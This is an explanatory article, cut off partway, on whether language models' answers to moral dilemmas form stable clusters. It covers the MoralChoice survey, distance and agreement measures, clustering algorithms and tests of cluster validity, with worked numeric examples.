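# Clustering the moral decisions of language models: whether ethical answers form stable groups across models

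## What it means for language models to share a moral profile

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and many people now ask them for moral advice. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied the moral leanings of these programs much as psychologists study those of people. They describe a situation, offer two or more possible actions, and record which one the model picks. A model's answers to many such scenarios form a list of numbers called its moral profile. Some researchers then group models with similar profiles. These groups are easy to produce but much harder to interpret.

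*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 680 scenarios in which neither of two actions is clearly better. In one, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her end her life. OpenAI's gpt-4, Google's text-bison-001 and two of Anthropic's Claude models all firmly chose to refuse. Agreement on one scenario means little, since four models choosing at random would all agree one time in eight. But across the whole survey, the correlation between the answers of any two of these models was at least 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with a second set of models, most of them open-source. All these models are long out of date, but it remains a puzzle that three competing companies built systems that gave such similar answers to questions with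 no agreed answer.

Whether models share a moral profile matters to people who consult them for advice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites work by Aharoni and colleagues in which people rated moral advice from language models above that of professional ethicists. If the leading models all give the same advice, it hardly matters which one a person consults, and asking a second adds little. Forecasting shows a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, averaging three such forecasters reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is harmless, because a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong together. But moral questions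 have no outcomes that would reveal a mistake all the models share.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

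So a model's "answer" about the dying mother is a distribution. It may refuse eight times in ten and assist twice. Scherrer and colleagues therefore drew ten samples for each of six question forms (three phrasings, each with the two actions in either order) and averaged the results. Lowering the temperature does not remove this variation. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to guess which emoji belonged to a tweet, at a temperature of only 0.2. The answers varied over five runs on more than half of the questions, while answers to mathematics problems stayed highly consistent.

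The text before a question also changes the probabilities of a model's answers. Companies that run chatbots usually put a system prompt, a standing instruction, before the user's message, and the same model can answer differently if the system prompt changes. Strictly, a moral profile describes a model with particular settings and a particular prompt.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which continues any text in whatever voice the text suggests. Asked about the dying mother, it might carry on the story instead of answering. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer by training it on requests paired with suitable replies. In preference training, people, or another model working from written principles, then compare several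 replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones.

Scherrer and colleagues suspected that the models' shared moral leaning came from preference training. Most of the models that agreed strongly with one another had been through it, though Google had not disclosed whether its model had. The open-source models had only had instruction tuning on academic data. But the two sets of models also differed in size and developer, and the survey could not separate the effects of these differences from those of preference training.

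### The answer table and what researchers group

The results form an answer table with one row per model and one column per scenario. Each cell holds a number, such as the share of a model's answers that favoured refusing. A model's moral profile is its row in this table. The columns can also stand for broader moral factors, such as fairness or loyalty. A cluster is a set of profiles that are closer to one another than to the rest, under a stated measure of distance.

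Papers that report "clusters" have often grouped quite different things, because the same mathematics works on almost anything that comes as a list of numbers. Clustering *models* means comparing one model's list of numbers with another's. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) did this with models' moral stances on various topics in various countries, joining the most similar models first. Two versions of the old GPT-2 joined early, and GPT-4o joined only near the end. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) instead clustered *scenarios*, so its clusters are types of situation and don't show which models are alike. Researchers can also cluster *single responses*, for instance to group differently worded replies that all mean "refuse", or *value words*, such as "honesty" and "autonomy", by how often they appear together in models' explanations.

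Zhang and colleagues report five clusters of people, not models, drawn from about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. When the researchers placed 106 language models on the same map as the respondents, the models were close together at its edge.

### The ethical vocabulary

Studies describe moral profiles with terms from philosophy and psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The classic form of consequentialism is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most good, on balance, for everyone. Deontology judges choices by standards other than their consequences, and its familiar forms hold that some acts are wrong however well they turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates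 the difference with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Consequentialism seems to require the killing if it has no other effects that matter, while deontology forbids it.

Different moral theories can lead to the same verdict, so one cannot infer the theory from the verdict alone. A deontologist may refuse to help the dying mother die because that kind of act is forbidden, while a consequentialist may refuse because they fear what it would lead to.

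Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, describes what people respond to rather than what is right. Its original version lists five sources of moral intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality.

Values are broader still. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so someone who prizes novelty tends to care less about tradition. Zhang and colleagues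 used profiles of ten numbers, one score for each value.

### Four claims in one phrase

"These models share a moral profile" can mean that they give similar answers, that they form a distinct group, that the group is stable, or that its members hold the same values. Each claim includes the one before it and adds to it, so each needs more evidence than the last.

Language models often give the same answers to moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. On average, two of these models gave the same label 91.2% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models reached the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. Most of the other 21 were cases that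 philosophers also dispute, such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb.

Agreement between models has to be compared with the agreement one would expect anyway. The 2023 survey had 680 hard scenarios and 687 easy ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Two models that agreed on every easy scenario and chose at random between the two options on every hard one would still match about 75% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 exam questions, and much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once it allowed for some questions being harder than others.

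Correcting for question difficulty can also hide similarities that models do share. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlations fell to noise because their method had attributed the models' common habits to question difficulty. A claim that models are similar therefore needs a stated baseline and a varied set of models.

**Models fall into distinct groups.** Here the rival explanation is a gradient, along which models differ by degrees with no natural break. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of acts and turned the choices into a rating for each moral foundation, on the system that ranks chess players. Take four of the ten. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Qwen3-Max differ by 24 points, adding up the gaps over all five foundations. Qwen3.5-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 differ by 23. Between the two pairs no gap is smaller than 58. That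 looks like two clear groups, until three more models go in between:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Total gap from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 1005 | 995 | 1000 | 1028 | 967 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 1004 | 1005 | 997 | 1023 | 962 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 995 | 1005 | 1005 | 1022 | 971 | 27 |
| Grok-4 | 993 | 1000 | 1009 | 1024 | 975 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 990 | 1000 | 1014 | 1018 | 983 | 22 |
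| Qwen3.5-Flash | 990 | 1005 | 1018 | 1014 | 976 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 989 | 1015 | 1018 | 1006 | 972 | 23 |

Now no step is larger than 27, and the break is gone. A clustering program would still divide these seven rows into two groups if told to. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that many algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any.

A 2018 psychology study of more than 1.5 million people reported four personality types. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary*, then applied its procedure to artificial data with a single skewed peak and no groups, and still found "meaningful clusters". Sampling can also create false groups. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, simulated a trait that varies smoothly, recruited patients and non-patients separately, and merged them. Tests designed to distinguish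 categories from continua then falsely indicated categories. A study that combines a few heavily trained commercial assistants with a batch of small academic models runs the same risk, because a gap between them may only reflect a lack of intermediate models in the sample. To support a claim of distinct groups, researchers have to show that their data differ from what continuous variation would produce.

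**The groups are stable.** Groups are stable if the same models end up together when researchers repeat the study with other wordings, scenarios, samples and model versions. A clear gap between groups in one dataset can still result from how the questions were phrased. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that moral judgments shift with the language of the prompt, the persona a model has to adopt, and framing. These shifts are a reason to doubt that groups are stable, but they don't rule it out, because a new wording that moves every model the same way changes the answers without changing the groups. The clustering method also needs to be checked for stability. In *Morality is Contextual*, a common algorithm sorted identical scenarios into different groups when only its random starting point changed. Even stable groups may not be distinct, since a method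 can repeatedly split a continuous range of models at the same arbitrary point.

**The groups reflect shared values.** Schwartz defines a value as holding across situations, so models that share one should also agree on cases unlike those in the table, and in what they do as well as what they say. Their reasons are also relevant. Machidon and colleagues asked which of ten moral principles made an act wrong. On everyday cases, the three leading models' selections overlapped by 0.687, where 1 means identical, while the human annotators' overlapped by only 0.420. The models therefore agreed more than the people did on reasons as well as verdicts, though they could still agree on a verdict for different reasons.

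The reasons a model states are weak evidence of its moral profile. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models used much the same high-minded moral language whatever the dilemma, and that some gave justifications that did not match their choices. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) addresses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable moral commitments.

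A commitment to preserving life would lead a model to refuse the dying mother's request, but so would a habit, picked up in preference training, of declining anything that mentions suicide. The two might produce different answers about a patient who asks doctors to switch off a ventilator. If the table has no column for a case like that, we can't tell from it which of the two the models share.

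## How groups are computed from a table of answers

Grouping models by their raw answers takes five steps. A researcher fills in the answer table, picks a measure of distance between rows, picks an algorithm that turns distances into groups, sets the number of groups, and tests the result. Each step involves a choice that can change the outcome, so two careful researchers can report different groups from the same answers.

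### Filling the table

The models' text replies have to be converted to numbers before they can go in the table. Scherrer and colleagues used a set of rules to match each reply to one of the two actions, discarded replies that matched neither, and averaged the rest over the six question forms. If a model gave no valid reply to a form, they entered 0.5 for it. This keeps the table complete, but it gives a model that refuses to answer the same number as one that chooses each action half the time, and it makes two models that refuse the same questions look alike.

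They also computed their groups using only models whose answers were fairly certain and consistent across question forms. This filter is reasonable because an erratic model has no clear profile to compare. But a hesitant model could lie between two groups, so removing such models can create a gap between the groups.

Rows are comparable only if researchers measure them in the same way. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* scored most of its models by the probabilities they gave to opposite statements, such as that divorce in a given country is "ethical" or "unethical". OpenAI's interface did not provide those probabilities for its chat models, so the researchers asked these models for a rating between -1 and 1. The paper warns that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable, but its tree of models includes both. GPT-4o joins the other models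 late in that tree, which may partly reflect how the researchers questioned it.

### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For two rows x and y with n columns:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two rows rise and fall together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

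Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two rows. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rows, 1 for uncorrelated rows and 2 for rows with a perfect negative correlation.

These two distances can disagree about which models belong together. Take three invented models and their probabilities of choosing action 1 in six scenarios:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
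| B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

In each scenario, A and B favour the same action, but A favours it more strongly. C's preferences are as weak as B's, but C favours the opposite action in scenarios 2 and 5.

By Euclidean distance, B's nearest neighbour is C. A and B differ by 0.2 in four scenarios and by 0.15 in two. The squares of these differences add up to 4 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.0225 = 0.205, and the distance is the square root, about 0.45. B and C differ only in scenarios 2 and 5, by 0.3 each time, so the squares add up to 0.18 and the distance is about 0.42.

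To compute the correlation, we first subtract each row's average, which is 0.5 for every row. This leaves 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.4 for A and exactly half of each number for B, so r is 1 and the distance between them is 0. For B and C, the products add up to 4 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.0225 = 0.115. Dividing by 0.205 gives r = 0.56 and a distance of 0.44, so B's nearest neighbour is now A.

Either answer can be right, depending on what the groups are meant to show. A and B belong together if the groups show which action a model leans towards. But if they show how often users will get each piece of advice, B's inconsistency also counts, and B is closer to C. A paper that reports groups should state which of these it means.

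Correlation also has a less obvious weakness. Suppose the researcher swaps the labels in scenarios 4 to 6, so that "action 1" is always the action that A prefers. The three rows become:

- A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9
- B: 0.7, 0.65, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.7
- C: 0.7, 0.35, 0.7, 0.7, 0.35, 0.7

Every pair of models now has a correlation of 1, because each row dips in the same two places, even though the models and the Euclidean distances between them have not changed. The correlation formula subtracts the row's average, which depends on which action the researcher arbitrarily called action 1. Subtracting 0.5 instead removes the problem.

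*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists another common distance, 1 − |r|, which ignores the sign of the correlation. It would be a bad choice for moral profiles, because two models that always gave opposite answers would count as identical. Other researchers don't use a distance and instead group models whose choices a single set of preferences could explain.

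### Correcting agreement for chance

Often a cell holds a single choice instead of a probability. The obvious measure of similarity is then the share of scenarios on which two models make the same choice. Suppose two models each pick the commonsense option 90% of the time, independently of each other. Both pick it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scenarios, and both pick the other option in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of scenarios, even though all they share is a tendency to pick the commonsense option.

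Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option. In the example both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. The correction is often large. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data* (2025), models matched human ratings of text up to 79% of the time, but the kappas between people and models were only 0.34 to 0.44.

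Kappa depends on how the researcher codes the answers. Suppose the commonsense option is listed first in half the scenarios, and the table records "first" or "second" instead of "commonsense" or "not". Each model then picks "first" half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.5, and kappa for the same two models rises from 0 to (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) criticizes ordinary kappa for not adjusting for accuracy, and computes chance agreement from each model's accuracy instead. That works for exam questions and easy moral scenarios. A hard dilemma has no correct option, so the researcher needs another baseline, such as how many models pick each action.

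A researcher can also estimate chance agreement by simulation. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models on questions about images, created 100 artificial responders for each model, with the model's accuracy but randomly placed errors. Simulation is easier than a formula to adapt to messy tables. But no method helps if two models always pick the same option, because chance agreement is then 1 and kappa is undefined, as *Pothen* (2026) points out. A table full of easy scenarios comes close to this, with too few disagreements to compare.

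Recording only the top choice also discards information. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that split their probability 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.51 to 0.49. The splits are nearly identical, but the top choices differ. A model at 0.99 to 0.01 has the same top choice as one at 0.51 to 0.49, though the first is nearly certain and the second is almost evenly split. Goel and colleagues therefore use the probabilities in their measure.

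### What noise does to a correlation

A model's row is an estimate from a limited number of samples, and estimates contain noise. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The reliability of a row is the correlation between two separate measurements of it. Suppose the true correlation between two models is 0.9. If both rows have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both have a reliability of 0.95, it is 0.86.

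Differences in reliability can make similar models appear to form separate groups. For example, four models might have nearly the same leanings, with a true correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Two answer steadily, with a reliability of 0.95, and two answer erratically, with a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.86 for the steady pair, 0.45 for the erratic pair, and 0.62 for a mixed pair. A clustering algorithm will join the steady models first and add the others later, so the result looks like a core group with two outsiders even though all four have nearly the same leanings. A tight cluster of large commercial models with small ones scattered around it could arise this way.

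One remedy for noisy rows is to measure each row twice, estimate its reliability, and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction becomes imprecise when reliability is low, and can give a correlation above 1. Collecting more samples is safer, but raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.95 takes 19 times as many by the Spearman-Brown formula. Both remedies assume that the two models' errors are independent. If both models tend to pick whichever action comes first, that shared habit can raise their correlation, and drawing more samples with the same wording won't remove it.

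### Choosing an algorithm

**Hierarchical clustering** starts with every model in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. The merges form a tree, and the height of each join shows how far apart the two clusters were. The researcher needs a rule, called a linkage, for measuring the distance between clusters that contain several models.

Average linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the average distance over all pairs with one model from each. For the three invented models, with Euclidean distance, B and C merge at 0.42. A is 0.45 from B and 0.75 from C, so it joins them at 0.60. With correlation distance, A and B merge at 0 and C joins them at 0.44. Ward linkage, which assumes compact groups, instead merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between each model and its cluster's average.

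scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the guide to a popular library of machine-learning software, notes that merging tends to make large clusters larger, which leaves uneven sizes, and that Ward linkage gives the most regular ones. Even sizes are a drawback if the truth is nine similar models and one oddity. Ward linkage also works only with Euclidean distance, so the guide recommends average linkage for other measures. There is a way round this for correlation: if the researcher first rescales every row to the same average and spread, the squared Euclidean distance is proportional to 1 − r.

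**K-means** needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k starting centres, assigns each model to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its models, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. It assumes round groups of similar spread, and it can stop at a solution that is not the best.

Both faults show up in the seven models whose moral-foundation ratings formed an unbroken series. With k set to 2, one centre starting at Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and the other at a second model, k-means stops in three different places:

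| Second starting centre | Models grouped with Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Qwen3-Max | 680 |
| GLM-5 | Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 | 671 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2, Grok-4 | 644 |

Software usually runs k-means from many starting points and keeps the result with the lowest total. Here that would split the series between Grok-4 and GLM-5, which are no further apart than most neighbours in the series. Average and Ward linkage both split it between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Ward linkage is designed to minimise the same total as k-means, but it ends at a higher value, 680, because it cannot undo an early merge.

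The adjusted Rand index measures how far two such groupings agree. It starts from pairs of models. Seven models make 21 pairs. Take the groupings in the first and last rows of the table. Five pairs are together in both and six are apart in both, so the groupings treat 11 of the 21 pairs alike, a share of 0.52. Random groupings with the same group sizes would average 0.50. The index rescales the difference, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identity:

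adjusted Rand index = (share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

For these two groupings it is 0.05, so they agree barely better than chance, even though the same algorithm produced both from the same seven rows with the same k.

**HDBSCAN** looks for regions where models are densely packed. It links each model to its neighbours, then removes the links from longest to shortest and tracks which sets stay connected. Any set that reaches a minimum size counts as a cluster, and isolated models are labelled as noise. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance, and the groups can have any shape. But the method assumes that real groups are denser than the space between them, and density is hard to judge with twenty models spread over hundreds of columns. Density also depends on which models the researcher included. Six versions of one model make a dense region whether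 or not they represent a moral type. By default, HDBSCAN also won't return a single cluster containing every model, although a researcher may want to test for that result.

Researchers often use **principal component analysis** to look for groups, although it does not form them. It finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the models along the first two directions gives a map. This assumes that the largest differences are the interesting ones. Two groups that differ only along the third direction will overlap on the map.

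The map can also show groups that do not exist. Suppose there are four models and four scenarios, and each model is the only one to choose action 1 in a different scenario. Every pair of models is then the same distance apart, 1.41. Three directions tie for the most variation, but the map has only two axes, so the program's choice of axes is arbitrary. One valid choice puts two of the models on exactly the same spot, well away from the other two. The map is useful as an illustration if the paper states how much of the variation the two axes capture, but the evidence for groups has to come from the full table.

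### Choosing the number of groups

*Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) explains that the traditional way to get groups from a tree is to cut it at a fixed height, so the number of groups depends on the height chosen. K-means gives even less guidance on that number, since it returns k groups from any data with at least k distinct rows.

Researchers often try several values of k and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the models in the next nearest cluster. Its score is then:

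s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. With only one group, there is no other group to compare against, so b does not exist and the score is undefined. A researcher who chooses k by this score therefore cannot conclude that all the models form a single group.

A fairly good score does not rule out a continuum either. Six points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line have no gap that separates them into groups, yet splitting them in the middle gives a silhouette score of 0.51, better than the 0.42 for three groups of two. The best two-way division of the seven models scores 0.36.

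Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score also gives an answer when every option is poor. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studied the internal activity of one model, OLMo-2 7B, as it processed moral text. It used the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from two to eight. The resulting clusters had silhouette scores of only 0.06 to 0.08 and bore almost no relation to the moral foundations the researchers had used to label the text.

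*Morality is Contextual* shows how much the result depends on k in a case where the correct groups are known. Its 300 scenarios include fifty for each of six actions, such as stealing and euthanasia. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and ran k-means on these lists. With k set to six, the clusters matched the six actions almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.976. When the researchers used the silhouette score to choose k, they got twelve clusters, and the index fell to 0.786.

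Language models also condensed each scenario into a short description of the act before clustering. Choosing the number of groups by silhouette score then gave anywhere from 7 to 14, depending on the model and the instruction. Most of the extra groups were subdivisions of the six actions, so the clusters reflected real differences between scenarios. But the output alone would not have revealed that there were six actions, and researchers who cluster models do not know the right number in advance. The near-perfect result was also possible partly because the scenarios were worded in fairly uniform ways.

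### Testing the result

The easiest test is to run the algorithm again from a different random start. In *Morality is Contextual*, k-means failed this test in a separate analysis that grouped the scenarios for each action by how people had judged them (blame, neutral or support). The researchers preferred their own method, which compares each new scenario with the existing groups and opens a new group if none is close enough. They also ran that method on artificial data with only one source plus noise, and it correctly returned one group. Running a method on artificial data like this is one of the most useful checks, and any clustering study could include it.

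Bootstrapping tests whether the groups depend on a handful of scenarios. From a table with 100 scenarios, the researcher draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, so some scenarios appear more than once and others are left out. They rebuild the tree, check whether the same models group together, and repeat the process a thousand times or more. A group that appears in 95% of the trees does not depend on a few odd scenarios. Kimes and colleagues describe a software package, pvclust, that uses this kind of resampling. If a dataset contains ten variants of the same story, the researcher should draw whole stories instead of single scenarios, or the groups will look more stable than they are.

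Stable groups can be wrong even when the data contain clusters. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) gives the example of data with three clumps, two of them close together. If k, the number of groups, is set to 2, nearly every sample gives the same result, because merging the close pair is always the best option. She also shows that groupings become less stable as k grows, even when the data have no clusters. Picking the most stable k therefore favours small numbers unless one corrects for this trend, usually by comparing how stable the groupings are in the real data and in artificial data without clusters.

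A common way to make the artificial data is to shuffle each column of the table separately. Every scenario keeps its mix of answers, but the rows no longer belong to real models. This makes the test for groups too easy to pass. If models vary smoothly from cautious to permissive, their answers to different scenarios will be related, and shuffling destroys that relation. The real table will then look more structured than the shuffled ones even though it contains no groups.

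A stricter test compares the real data with data from a single group that has the same overall shape. Kimes and colleagues measure the strength of a two-way split by dividing the squared distances within the two clusters by the total squared distance from the overall average. Lower values mean tighter clusters. The best split of the seven models gives 644 / 1,531 = 0.42. A single bell curve cut down the middle gives 0.36, so a value this low can occur without two separate groups. The test therefore simulates many tables from one bell-shaped distribution with a spread similar to the real data's in each direction, clusters each table in the same way, and counts how often they split at least as cleanly as the real data.

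When applied to a whole tree, this test starts at the top split and moves down only as long as each split passes. Testing many splits makes a false positive more likely, so the threshold is stricter for smaller branches. In a tree of 20 models with an overall error rate of 5%, the split in a branch of 11 models must pass at 2.6%.

The test rejects any data that are not bell-shaped, which is a problem for moral profiles because probabilities of choosing an action often pile up near 0 and 1. A single lopsided group could fail for that reason alone, much like the skewed artificial data that Katahira and colleagues used. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) instead compares the data with a distribution that has one peak but need not be a bell curve. This method works with hierarchical clustering as well as other methods, so it is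 the better choice for most answer tables.

The number of models sets a further limit. In their simulations, Kimes and colleagues did not test branches with fewer than ten rows, and the study that produced the seven ratings had only ten models. Adding scenarios would make each model's profile more precise but would not add rows.

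## Groups found in two-option moral dilemmas

MoralChoice, a 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues, was the first large study to group language models by their moral choices. The models it tested are now outdated, but researchers still use its scenarios and measures. The two clusters it found are the natural place to start when asking whether models fall into distinct moral groups.

### Writing the scenarios

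The survey builds on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Five forbid harm: killing, causing pain, disabling people, and depriving them of freedom or pleasure. The other five protect trust by forbidding people to deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and by requiring them to do their duty.

For the ambiguous scenarios, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand and gave five at a time to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples. They instructed the model to add a detail that makes breaking the rule tempting, with action 1 following the rule and action 2 breaking it. They checked about 2,000 candidates and kept 680. For the unambiguous set, gpt-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios. Three annotators judged each one, and the researchers kept the 687 in which a majority found one action clearly better.

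In most of the 680 ambiguous scenarios, action 1 keeps the rule and action 2 breaks it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, counted the annotators' labels and found this pattern in 535 scenarios and the reverse in only nine. The average of a model's row therefore shows roughly how strictly it keeps the rules. Scherrer and colleagues based their clusters on Pearson correlation, which subtracts that average, so the clusters reflect the scenarios in which each model is stricter or laxer than usual rather than how strict it is overall.

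Suppose two models each break the rule in one scenario out of ten, but never in the same one. They both usually follow the rule and give the same answer 80% of the time, yet the correlation between their answers is −0.11. If they broke the rule in the same scenarios, the correlation would be 1.

### From sixty answers to one number

Of the 28 models, 12 were open-source and 16 were available only through their developers' interfaces. The smallest had 80 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Three phrasings, each used with the actions in both orders, gave six question forms. One phrasing asked for the letter A or B, one asked the model to copy out its chosen action, and one asked whether it preferred the first action to the second, yes or no. Each model answered each form ten times per ambiguous scenario at a temperature of 1, for a total of 60 answers, and five times per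 unambiguous scenario.

The **action likelihood** is the total probability of all replies that mean "I choose this action", given one question form. Its estimate is the share of valid samples in which the model chose the action. The **marginal action likelihood** is the average over the six question forms, and this is the number in the answer table.

Two further measures describe how firm that number is. The first starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the action likelihood in one question form, its entropy is:

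H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and 1 when it is evenly split. Averaging it over the six forms gives the **average entropy**. The second measure, **question-form consistency**, shows how little the answers depend on the form. The paper defines it through the divergence of each form's answers from the average answer, which for equally weighted forms works out as:

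consistency = 1 − [H(marginal action likelihood) − average entropy]

Take the scenario of the dying mother and three invented models:

| Invented model | Refusals out of ten, in each of the six forms | Marginal likelihood of refusing | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually refuses | 10, 10, 9, 9, 6, 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Always picks the action listed first | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
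| Chooses at random | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The first model refuses in 48 of 60 answers, so its marginal likelihood of refusing is 0.80. The entropies of its six question forms are 0, 0, 0.47, 0.47, 0.97 and 0.97, which average 0.48. The entropy of 0.80 is 0.72. The difference, 0.24, is the uncertainty that comes from changing the question form, so the consistency is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The other two models have the same marginal likelihood, but one has low entropy within each form and changes its answer with the order of the options, while the other has high entropy in every form.

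Scherrer and colleagues called a model certain if its average entropy over all scenarios was below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20, and consistent if its consistency score was above 0.6.

### The two clusters

On the unambiguous scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action. The smallest models were often unsure, and some models made odd choices in scenarios about games and sport. For example, at least seven of the 28 strongly preferred to take a shortcut in a marathon if nobody was likely to notice. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were undecided, as the researchers had expected. Seven models were much more decisive, and six of those were commercial.

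The researchers then took the models that were both certain and consistent on the ambiguous scenarios, correlated their rows, and built a tree with two main branches. One, the commercial cluster, contained models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere. The other, the mixed cluster, contained all the open-source models that had passed the filter, plus two commercial models from AI21 Labs.

The commercial cluster split again, and one part was a tight group of gpt-4, text-bison-001, claude-v1.3 and claude-instant-v1.1. These four models had correlations of at least 0.75 with one another and at most 0.28 with the mixed cluster. They agreed on more than keeping rules. All four gave at least 75% probability to refusing the dying mother's request, but also to using deadly force to stop a prison breakout and to a doctor in a refugee camp taking medicine from a pharmacy against orders. They sometimes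 disagreed. For example, gpt-4 differed strongly from the other three on whether to force a sick sister to take her medicine.

The remaining models in the commercial cluster all had some weak correlation with models in the mixed cluster. This places them between the tight group and the mixed cluster, which is consistent with a gradient. Scherrer and colleagues describe the two main clusters as distinct, but they did not test whether the split was sharper than continuous variation would produce.

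### What could have produced the split

The researchers present their own explanation, preference training, as a hypothesis, and their list of models contains evidence on both sides.

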